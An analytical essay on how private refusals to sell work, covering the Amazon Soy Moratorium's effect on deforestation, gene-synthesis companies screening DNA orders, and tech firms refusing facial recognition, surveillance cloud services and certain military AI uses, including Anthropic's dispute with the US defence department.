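Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to isolate the pact's effect on total clearing. They used the fact that the pact applied only in the Amazon biome, the region of natural rainforest, and not in the neighboring Cerrado savanna. They also used the fact that it mattered mainly on land where soy grows well.

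On such land in the Amazon biome, yearly clearing fell from 3.2% of the remaining forest before the pact to 1.1% in the decade after it. In the nearest part of the Cerrado, which has the same state governments, it fell from 2.7% to about 1.3%, so the drop was about 0.7 percentage points larger in the Amazon. The same comparison on land unsuited to soy, where the pact should have changed little, showed a gap of only 0.13 points, small enough to be due to chance. A statistical model that combines the two comparisons and controls for other influences estimates that the pact lowered yearly clearing by 0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.98.

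Over ten years, the pact prevented the clearing of an estimated 18,000 square kilometres of forest, or 35% of what would otherwise have been cleared on the land in question. The true figure could plausibly be 50% lower or higher. The pact accounts for about a quarter of the fall in clearing on soy-suited Amazon land between 2002 and 2016.

The design rules out many rival explanations. A fall in the soy price would have reduced clearing for soy on both sides of the boundary, and a general crackdown in the Amazon would have protected land unsuited to soy as well. The design can't rule out another change that began around 2006 and affected only soy-suited land in the Amazon biome, but the estimate held up in tests of several candidates, including limits on bank credit for farmers who cleared illegally.

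They also found that the pact worked only where someone could catch a violator. The table gives their estimates for forest suited to soy in Mato Grosso and Pará.

| Situation of the forest | Change in yearly clearing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Pact applied, no monitoring or registration | −0.16 (could be chance) |
| Pact and property registration | −1.15 |
| Pact and monitoring | −1.14 |
| Pact, monitoring and registration | −1.53 |
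| Registration without the pact | −0.05 (could be chance) |

Some of the difference may come from which farmers registered. Those who wanted to sell to the traders had reason both to register and to leave the forest standing. But the traders clearly depended on the state, which paid for the satellite record and the registry.

A study by IBCI, a Brazilian competition institute, concluded that the pact had not reduced deforestation, and an agribusiness association opposed to the pact submitted the study to the Supreme Court. Experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil (2026) said its methods were flawed. The studies favourable to the pact are not fully independent of each other, because Gibbs and Rausch worked on both the 2015 and the 2020 papers. Still, the 2020 study is carefully designed, and it would take a strong rebuttal to bring its estimate of the pact's effect down to zero.

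### Where the soy and the clearing could go instead

Farmers planted most of the new soy on old pasture. Output in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the Bren School, the environmental school where Heilmayr works. Farmers had plenty of room to expand. *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, by Rausch, Reis and colleagues (published in revised form in Science in July 2026), estimates that between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land had already lost its forest before the cut-off date. Complying usually meant planting one field instead of another, which cost farmers little. Since total output kept growing, the pact probably didn't raise the world soy price enough to cause much clearing in other countries.

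Soy planted on old pasture may displace cattle, however, and ranchers can clear forest to replace the pasture they sold. Heilmayr and colleagues repeated their analysis using only land that had not become soy fields by 2017. They found no significant rise in clearing in the Amazon or the nearby Cerrado compared with more distant parts of the Cerrado. Ranchers may have had less reason to clear forest suited to soy once they could no longer sell the land to soy farmers.

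The Cerrado is the most obvious place for leakage. Gibbs and colleagues found that between 11% and 23% of each year's new soy there replaced native vegetation from 2007 to 2013. In the newest farming frontier, in the eastern Cerrado, the share was nearly 40%. But soy was already spreading in the Cerrado, so we can't tell from these shares how much of the clearing would have happened anyway. If the pact had pushed farmers across the boundary from the Amazon, clearing should have risen most on soy-suited land near that boundary. Heilmayr and colleagues found no such pattern, and no relative increase on soy-suited land further away. They say they cannot rule out more distant or indirect leakage, so they make no claim about the pact's effect on deforestation worldwide.

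Traders that never signed the pact bought about a tenth of the Amazon's soy. The working group had found only 64,316 hectares of soy in breach of the pact, 1.4% of all the soy grown in the Amazon biome. The non-signers bought about seven times that much, so they could have taken the whole non-compliant crop and left more of the compliant soy to the participants. Leakage might therefore have been nearly complete, as it can be when firms refuse a single customer.

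Few farmers cleared land and sold their soy to traders outside the pact, probably for several reasons. They would have needed a willing buyer every year, possibly for decades, and most of the likely buyers had refused. The large traders also lend to farmers, and the pact barred them from financing soy on newly cleared land. Farmers could also usually plant on old pasture instead. Rausch and colleagues found that the average number of participating traders buying in each Amazon municipality rose under the pact, while the number of holdouts barely changed. This suggests that the holdouts didn't rush in, but these figures count companies rather than tonnes, so a few holdouts may have bought much more than before.

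Chinese demand weakened the moratorium less than one might expect, because the traders applied the rule when they bought from the farmer, wherever the soy was going. China is the largest buyer of Brazilian soy and was the main source of growth as Brazil's exports rose from about 83 million tonnes in 2020 to 98.8 million in 2024, according to Swissinfo. A Chinese importer that had never heard of the moratorium still received compliant soy if it bought from a participant. The same promise made by European supermarkets would have covered a far smaller share of the crop.

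### The farmers' complaint and the defenders' reply

The Forest Code requires farmers in the Amazon to keep forest on 80% of their property and lets them clear the rest, but the moratorium allowed no clearing. Aprosoja-MT, the growers' association of Mato Grosso, and other farm groups argued that the pact was a collective boycott by buyers, who were imposing terms that Congress had declined to impose. CADE, Brazil's competition authority, gave a similar reason for opening its case, that competing firms had jointly set conditions for buying soy. The complaint resembles the American objection to the dress designers' guild, that private firms had set themselves up as a government. In *Regulatory politics and hybrid governance*, even Ferraz Ziegert and Sotirov, who study the pact as a form of environmental regulation, call it a "state-like ban" that went beyond national law.

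A buyers' cartel normally pays suppliers less than they would get if buyers competed. Rausch and colleagues found that farm-gate soy prices were very similar in the Amazon and the nearby Cerrado, both before and during the pact. This makes it unlikely that the traders used the pact to underpay Amazon farmers as a whole. But Rausch and colleagues acknowledge that the data are municipal averages, so higher prices for other farmers could hide lower prices for excluded ones.

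They also argue that soy farmers lost little land. The pact put off limits only about 739,000 hectares of soy-suited land that had been legally cleared since 2008, and under 20,000 of those were on farms that already grew soy. Few soy farmers could use the 20% allowance anyway. Gibbs and colleagues found that only 2% of the soy farms they mapped in Mato Grosso had as much forest as the law required, so almost any clearing by the rest was illegal. CSR/UFMG also cites a report in the newspaper Agro Estadão that 97% of the blocked properties in the state had no licence.

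These figures leave out land that owners might have cleared without the pact. Rausch and colleagues estimate that private owners could legally clear another 9.1 million hectares of forest suited to soy. This forest lies on about 32,000 properties, of which only 155 grow soy. The pact's cost therefore probably fell mainly on landowners who hoped to clear forest and sell or lease the land, rather than on established soy farmers. The researchers describe the opposition as largely speculative, which may be right, but two of them work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, and WWF-Brazil helped to pay for the study. Owners who want to use land as the law allows have a real interest at stake, even if they plan to sell it. The EU's fairly tolerant rules on sustainability agreements still require more justification from firms with 90% of a market than from small ones.

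Supreme Court justices later disagreed about whether the pact broke competition law. Flávio Dino, who wrote the leading opinion, held that it was a normal exercise of private freedom to protect the environment and not a competition offence. Dias Toffoli said he considered it a cartel, though he thought CADE should decide. According to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*, he added that the pact hurt small and medium farmers and didn't protect the forest, because an owner could still clear the land and grow something else. Evidence suggests that owners seldom did so.

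### How the state made it expensive to stay

In 2024 Mato Grosso, which grows most of the Amazon's soy, passed Law 12.709. It denies tax benefits and grants of public land to companies that join agreements that restrict the expansion of farming more than the law requires. Rondônia passed a similar law. Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino at first suspended the Mato Grosso law, then let its main provision take effect on 1 January 2026. According to a Supreme Court document (STF, 2025), he reasoned that a state need not give new tax benefits to companies that demand more than the law does.

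Meanwhile, in August 2025, CADE's investigating arm opened proceedings against ABIOVE, ANEC and about 30 companies and ordered them to suspend the moratorium or be fined 250,000 reais a day. A court lifted the order about a week later. In November, Dino froze every case about the moratorium, including CADE's, until the Supreme Court could rule. *Soy Moratorium* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse, traces the case.

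The large traders left in January, when the tax law took effect and the competition case was on hold. ABIOVE said that individual companies could stay in the pact and give up the tax benefits. By July the moratorium's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). A trader that stayed would have paid more tax than rivals buying from the same farms, and its refusal would have protected less forest as others left. The unresolved competition case can only have made leaving more attractive.

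The Supreme Court began hearing the challenges to the state laws in March 2026, sent them to mediation, and ruled on 12 August after mediation failed. It upheld both the moratorium and the laws that punish companies for joining it. Six justices found the pact constitutional, while Toffoli and two others would have left that question to CADE, according to Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026). Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, voted against the state laws. He argued that governments may not use the tax system to penalise firms for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

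The court also ordered an end to the cases that accused the traders of acting illegally. CADE dismissed its own case in September without deciding whether the pact was anticompetitive. Aprosoja-MT asked it to continue parts of the investigation. On 7 October CADE refused, fined the association 250,000 reais for trying to delay the case and closed it for good. The traders can therefore revive the moratorium, but only if they give up the tax benefits. ABIOVE welcomed the court's ruling but referred to the moratorium in the past tense, as the Associated Press article *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) noted.

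### What the forest stands to lose

Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause at least 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing by 2035. They started from the recent clearing rate on soy-suited forest, about 0.64% a year, and added the 0.66 percentage points by which the pact was estimated to have lowered the rate in its first decade. Clearing over the period would then rise from 1.6 million hectares to 3.0 million.

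This assumes that the pact prevented as many percentage points of clearing in 2025 as it had when clearing was much faster. If the pact instead always cut clearing by the same proportion, 35%, its end would add only about 0.7 million hectares. Both estimates assume that the effect reverses fully and at once. Even the smaller one may be too high for the first few years, because farmers still have old pasture to plant and deforestation has fallen to its lowest level in a decade under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Either estimate could be too low if a future government enforces the Forest Code as weakly as Bolsonaro's did.

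ABIOVE says its members will keep some controls because European customers want them. Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil, who co-wrote the forecast, told Superinteressante's *Fim de “moratória da soja” ameaça a Amazônia* that this would split the market. About 15% of Brazilian soy goes to the European Union, and traders could supply all of it from old fields while selling soy from new ones in Brazil and Asia. In the leakage formula, if growers have an elasticity of 1 and the remaining buyers have an elasticity of 5, a refusal covering 90% of purchases cuts production by 60%, and one covering 15% cuts it by 3%. The 3% figure may overstate the effect, since Europe can switch to soy from old fields without anyone clearing less land.

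Rausch and colleagues propose replacing the pact with a public "green list" of properties with no clearing since 2008, run by the government or an independent body. Each trader would consult the list separately instead of agreeing with rivals to refuse crops, which would remove much of the competition problem. The tax problem might remain. The Mato Grosso law covers agreements, treaties and "any other forms of commitment", as quoted in STF (2025), so a trader that publicly promised to follow the list might lose its benefits even if it had never spoken to a rival.

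## DNA makers that screen orders, and those that do not

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence, usually online, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies, and nearly all orders are harmless. A few could be dangerous, because a virus is essentially a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and anyone can look up the code of many viruses. Microbiologists built the poliovirus from its sequence in 2002, at a cost of $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

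The same authors know of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, but they still think DNA synthesis is the best place to stop one. They compared it with more than 200 other points of control, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising, because a DNA order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is.

### The consortium and its checks

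In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. A group of German DNA makers drafted a code of conduct in 2008. In November 2009 five of the largest companies, Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common screening protocol.

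Members check each customer and compare each ordered gene with a database of pathogens that governments regulate. If the sequence matches, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the gene. According to *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*, members supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. They refuse smallpox sequences to everyone.

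Whether a DNA maker refuses an order usually depends on who is asking. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a gene that the company would refuse to sell to a stranger. Competition law is unlikely to be much of an obstacle to companies agreeing on screening rules, since American courts usually accept shared standards for selling a product safely.

The consortium is poorly equipped to check whether members screen orders as promised. A company must show that it can screen before it joins, but EBRC found that nobody was required to test it again afterwards. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a company that screens, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". A DNA order shipped without screening leaves no public trace, unlike a newly cleared field, which the soy traders could spot by satellite.

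### Where the 80% figure comes from

Writers on biosecurity often credit the consortium with about 80% of the market. The number comes from the founding press release, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, in which the five founders claimed about 80% of worldwide gene synthesis capacity. Bionity's 2009 report of the same title attributes the estimate to the companies. Capacity is what a firm could make, not what it sells, but other reports soon turned the figure into a share of output or sales. The trade magazine GEN wrote that the five produced 80% of all synthesized genes, and European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009) gave them 80% of the market.

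The consortium has since grown to 36 companies, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* still puts its share at about 80%. That could be right if outsiders grew as fast as the membership did, but later writers may have copied the old figure. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says only that the consortium has a majority of world capacity.

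Counting companies gives a much lower number. IFP estimates that roughly 200 firms make gene-length DNA, so the 36 members are at most 18% of them, and less if some members make only machines. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader count of more than 700 known providers and reports that only a small fraction have screening that an outsider can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, but researchers know little about them. Interviewers for *Screening State of Play* contacted 56 providers and other organisations, and 15 of the 18 that gave substantial answers were consortium members or the consortium itself.

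### Why high coverage gives less protection than it did for soy

A person who wants one dangerous piece of DNA needs to place only one order, whereas a farmer who cleared land in the Amazon needed a willing buyer after every harvest. About 160 makers of gene-length DNA are outside the consortium, and even a very small one could fill that order.

IFP disputes the conclusion that one careless supplier undoes the work of the rest. It argues that an attacker usually can't tell which companies screen, and that ordering from one that does may lead to a police visit. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

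A simplified version of their model makes it easier to see what the argument needs. Suppose that a would-be attacker picks companies at random, that a company which screens catches 90% of dangerous orders, and that the attacker keeps trying until he either succeeds or is in custody. Let c be the share of companies that screen, and r the probability that a caught order leads to an arrest. His chance of eventually getting the DNA is

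(1 − 0.9c) / (1 − 0.9c + 0.9cr)

| Companies that screen | No arrests (r = 0) | Half of caught orders lead to arrest | All caught orders lead to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 84% | 73% |
| 60% | 100% | 63% | 46% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 10% |

If companies only refuse suspect orders, even universal screening just delays a persistent attacker. Most of the protection comes from reporting the attacker. A drug maker that refused to sell to a prison did not need to do more, but a DNA maker that declines an order without reporting it may just send the customer to a competitor.

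IFP's full model, developed with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, also accounts for people who are too frightened to order at all. In that model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and protection improves rapidly once 50 to 60% of companies screen. The simple formula has no such threshold, so the rapid improvement probably depends on the assumptions about deterrence. Those assumptions are hard to check because nobody is known to have tried to order DNA for an attack. Car thieves may be easier to deter, since they steal for money and can switch to a safer crime, whereas a person planning mass murder may accept a far higher risk of prison.

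IFP's target for 2030 is that 80% of companies, or about 160 makers of gene-length DNA, screen their orders. That is a much more demanding goal than the consortium's 80% of capacity. The target also assumes that attackers do not know which companies fail to screen. If they can find out, their chance of success is close to 100% whatever the coverage.

Compliance tests suggest that the industry is well short of that goal. IFP describes a 2025 study in which many companies appeared to ship potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other experts hotly debated the study's methods, but several unpublished studies, including one that IFP's authors worked on, supported the general finding that current screening would not stop a determined buyer.

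### Machines that print DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user doesn't have to order it from a supplier. The manufacturer deals with the customer when it sells the machine and may never learn what the customer makes with it. Checking the buyer at the time of sale helps only a little, because the machine may work for years and change hands.

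The machine itself therefore has to refuse orders. IFP says that cryptographic methods make this possible even for a device with no internet connection, and that building the checks in now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. Few laboratories own one so far, but the machines are on course to spread and to make longer sequences. Writing for Sentinel Bio in November 2026, Monrad, Janika and Tessa said in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they could tell, nobody was working full-time on securing these machines. They also warned that, because of technical advances, screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself.

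### Who pays for screening

DNA makers lose little revenue by refusing orders, because they refuse few. The main cost of screening is checking the orders they accept. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that the German code of 2008 relied on human experts to review matches, which proved expensive as the price of DNA fell.

Software has since made sequence checks cheap, so most of the cost of screening is now in checking customers. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer who orders once, the check would cost 7% to 20% of the price. A competitor that skips it can charge less and ship sooner. If DNA prices halve and the cost of checking stays the same, the competitor's saving doubles as a share of the price.

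A company that screens gets almost none of the benefit, which goes to everyone who might have caught a disease made with misused DNA. Without good records, investigators would struggle even to trace the DNA to the company that sold it. Gammack thinks that if guidance is voluntary, some company will eventually choose certain revenue over following it.

Lowering the cost of screening helps. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists free screening tools, including SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism, which charities support. In the study that IFP cites, artificial intelligence reduced the cost of a customer check to $1.18, less than 2% of even a $70 order, with no loss of accuracy. But even a cheap check adds some cost, and a company that considers the danger remote has little reason to do one.

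### From purchase conditions to law

The American government published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (April 2024), scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy their DNA from companies that screened. This gave suppliers, including those abroad, a commercial reason to screen. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

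However, the framework let suppliers attest to their own compliance. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement took eighteen months.

The White House released the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how it works. Federal grant recipients must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop DNA synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that such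 a service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

These rules fix some of the consortium's main weaknesses, since NIST will test suppliers and the police will be told about suspect orders. But they reach only buyers with federal money, so a supplier whose customers are all private can ignore them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes experts who raise further doubts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford points out that NIST has a lot to do quickly without certain funding.

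The policy may also weaken the deterrent that IFP relies on. The government will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Scientists need the list to comply, but IFP had warned five months earlier that naming the companies that screen would show people trying to avoid screening which other companies to try. The harm depends on how many unlisted companies also screen.

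A law covering every supplier would largely avoid this problem within the United States. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Members of the House introduced their own bill, H.R. 10197, in August. Major American DNA makers support such a law because it would impose the same costs on rivals that now avoid them. Both bills were still pending in mid-November, and NTI was urging Congress to merge and pass them early in its next term.

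Other governments had made less progress when IFP reviewed them in June 2026. Britain issued screening guidance in October 2024, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and had since named mandatory screening a priority. An analysis cited by IFP estimated that a British mandate would avoid £3.50 in pandemic losses for every £1 spent. The European Union had included screening in its planned Biotech Act. IFP mentions no comparable measure in China but says leading Chinese companies had taken significant steps of their own.

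China's position matters because it has 33% of the world's gene-length DNA makers, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Laws in the US and the EU would together bind only 36% of companies, well below the level at which IFP's model starts to show much benefit. Adding China would raise the share to 69%.

American rules can influence some Chinese firms through their American customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a mandate would bar companies that refuse to screen from the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, think this pressure may spread screening worldwide. It should work well on exporters, but a small company that sells only at home has no American business to lose and could still fill a dangerous order.

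## AI and cloud companies that refused police and military customers

A technology company that turns away a police force or an army risks more than the single sale a DNA maker loses by refusing a suspicious order, because the government may be one of its largest customers and can also change the rules it works under. Rivals can often take over quickly, because software costs almost nothing to copy and one data centre can store a customer's files about as well as another. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withheld facial recognition from American police in 2020, and Microsoft cut off part of the service it sold to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude AI models for two purposes, and the government retaliated.

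### Facial recognition for American police

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces, such as mugshots, and lists the closest matches. Researchers had warned for years that many of these systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a black man, and the protests that followed put pressure on companies that equipped the police.

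Three large companies responded within four days. On 8 June IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon barred police for one year from using its service, Rekognition, and hoped this would give Congress time to pass rules. On 11 June Microsoft said it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and would not until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

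Microsoft and Amazon gave up very little business by refusing to sell facial recognition to police. Microsoft had no sales to police departments, although documents obtained by the ACLU showed that it had pitched the technology to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration. Amazon's service, Rekognition, had a handful of publicly known police customers. The best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, stopped using it.

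Most police forces bought facial recognition from specialists. When Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, they relied on a search by the Michigan State Police, whose contractor used algorithms from NEC and Rank One. NEC and Idemia had long sold fingerprint systems to police, so they already had contracts and connections to police databases. Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from the internet, claimed more than 600 law enforcement customers in January 2020 and more than 2,400 a year later. Clearview was already growing fast before the refusals in June 2020, so they probably explain little of that increase.

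If the three companies had supplied 5% of police purchases, a generous assumption, their withdrawal would have cut police use by a quarter of one per cent. This assumes that demand is as unresponsive as in the earlier examples (d = 0.5) and that holdouts can expand easily (e = 10).

The pledges lasted longer than might be expected, but they covered less than they seemed to. Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, after Congress had passed no legislation. In early 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to search images and video for content such as weapons and nudity. Amazon's moratorium did not prohibit this use because it covered only the comparison of faces by police in criminal investigations. Microsoft tightened its rules, and in 2024 it also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. In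 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about £54.7 million with the British Home Office for a system that would match suspects' faces and fingerprints. IBM said the contract was consistent with its pledge because the system was not general-purpose and could not be used for mass surveillance.

City governments, unlike the companies, could stop their own police from buying facial recognition from any vendor. Boston banned official use of the technology later in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, followed in September. But The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which had similar bans, had got around them by asking neighbouring forces to run searches.

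### What Microsoft could see and shut off

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store Palestinians' phone calls. According to Amnesty International, the system collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft opened a review on 15 August and disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions on 25 September.

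In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. To protect customers' privacy, it did not open any of the ministry's files. Microsoft's records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper for its reporting, which drew partly on sources with information that Microsoft could not get itself.

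A cloud provider can see how much space a customer rents, where, and which services the customer pays for. It usually doesn't know whether the files are phone calls or payroll records, and if the customer encrypts them with its own keys, the provider may be unable to find out. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that an earlier review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Three months later, journalists with sources inside the unit knew much more than the review had found. A provider that has to rely on leaks will have difficulty enforcing a rule against surveillance.

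Shutting off a service is far easier than detecting misuse. The customer's files and programs are on the provider's machines, so the provider can disable a subscription remotely, while a drug maker would have to recover drugs it had already supplied. The provider can also disable some services and keep others running. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products, and Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work in Israel.

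### How long a customer needs to move

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to Guardian reporting reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions 50 days after the first article, when the data was probably already gone.

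Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* restated this plan as a transfer already under way. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so nobody has publicly confirmed that Amazon took the data.

Migration between clouds is a form of leakage, and its speed depends on what the customer has to move. The Guardian put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Copying that much would take about 74 days over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but about a week over a 100-gigabit-per-second one, which a large organisation can arrange. Programs take longer to move if they depend on services that only one provider offers, because engineers have to rewrite and test them. A customer that loses a translation or search tool for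 some months may be worse off even if it keeps every recording.

When a provider investigates openly for weeks, it also gives an intelligence service time to leave. But acting at once may cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong. Microsoft chose the fairer procedure, which made its refusal much less effective at denying the unit its archive.

Amazon and Google may not have been free to refuse service as Microsoft did. They supply the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that this contract forbids them to suspend the government's access, even if the government breaks their terms of service. If so, Israel had protected itself against a refusal four years before Microsoft's, and a military unit that moved from Azure to either company would gain that protection.

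### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms and the dispute that followed. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

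These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and once the department had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Anthropic had less control over its customer than Microsoft had over Unit 8200, and it relied on the department to follow the contract.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept the two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Suppliers then had to accept every lawful use or lose the whole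 contract, so Anthropic could not sell Claude for most purposes and withhold it for two, as it had wanted.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that many of his other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treats a company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. On 26 February, Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

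Employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to keep the same two limits. Some of them later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement reflected two principles the department already accepted, opposition to domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". The two disagreed partly about whether a clause that restates existing law restricts anything.

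Anthropic was once in a strong position to refuse. It was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, so for a while the department had little choice of supplier there. By February 2026 the department had other suppliers, and one willing software supplier can serve an entire military.

### How the government retaliated

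On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the defence department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, called this a "secondary boycott", meaning a boycott aimed at those who deal with the target. It resembled the boycott that Broadway-Hale organised against Klor's, except that the organiser was a government.

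The formal designation followed in early March. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so if "multiple" means at least two, the retaliation would have cost Anthropic at least twenty times the agreement's average annual value. Anthropic made the estimate for a lawsuit and assumed that the ban would stand in full, so it may be high, but even a tenth of that loss would have exceeded what the agreement was worth in an average year.

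A powerful buyer can therefore penalize a firm for refusing, on top of the lost sale, much as Mato Grosso penalized the soy traders. Other developers could see the penalty, which gave them a reason not to join the refusal, whatever they thought of the two uses.

The government soon softened its position. Its lawyers told the California court that the designation would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced its new model, Mythos, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Officials' strong demand for Anthropic's product probably protected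 the company more than the other developers did.

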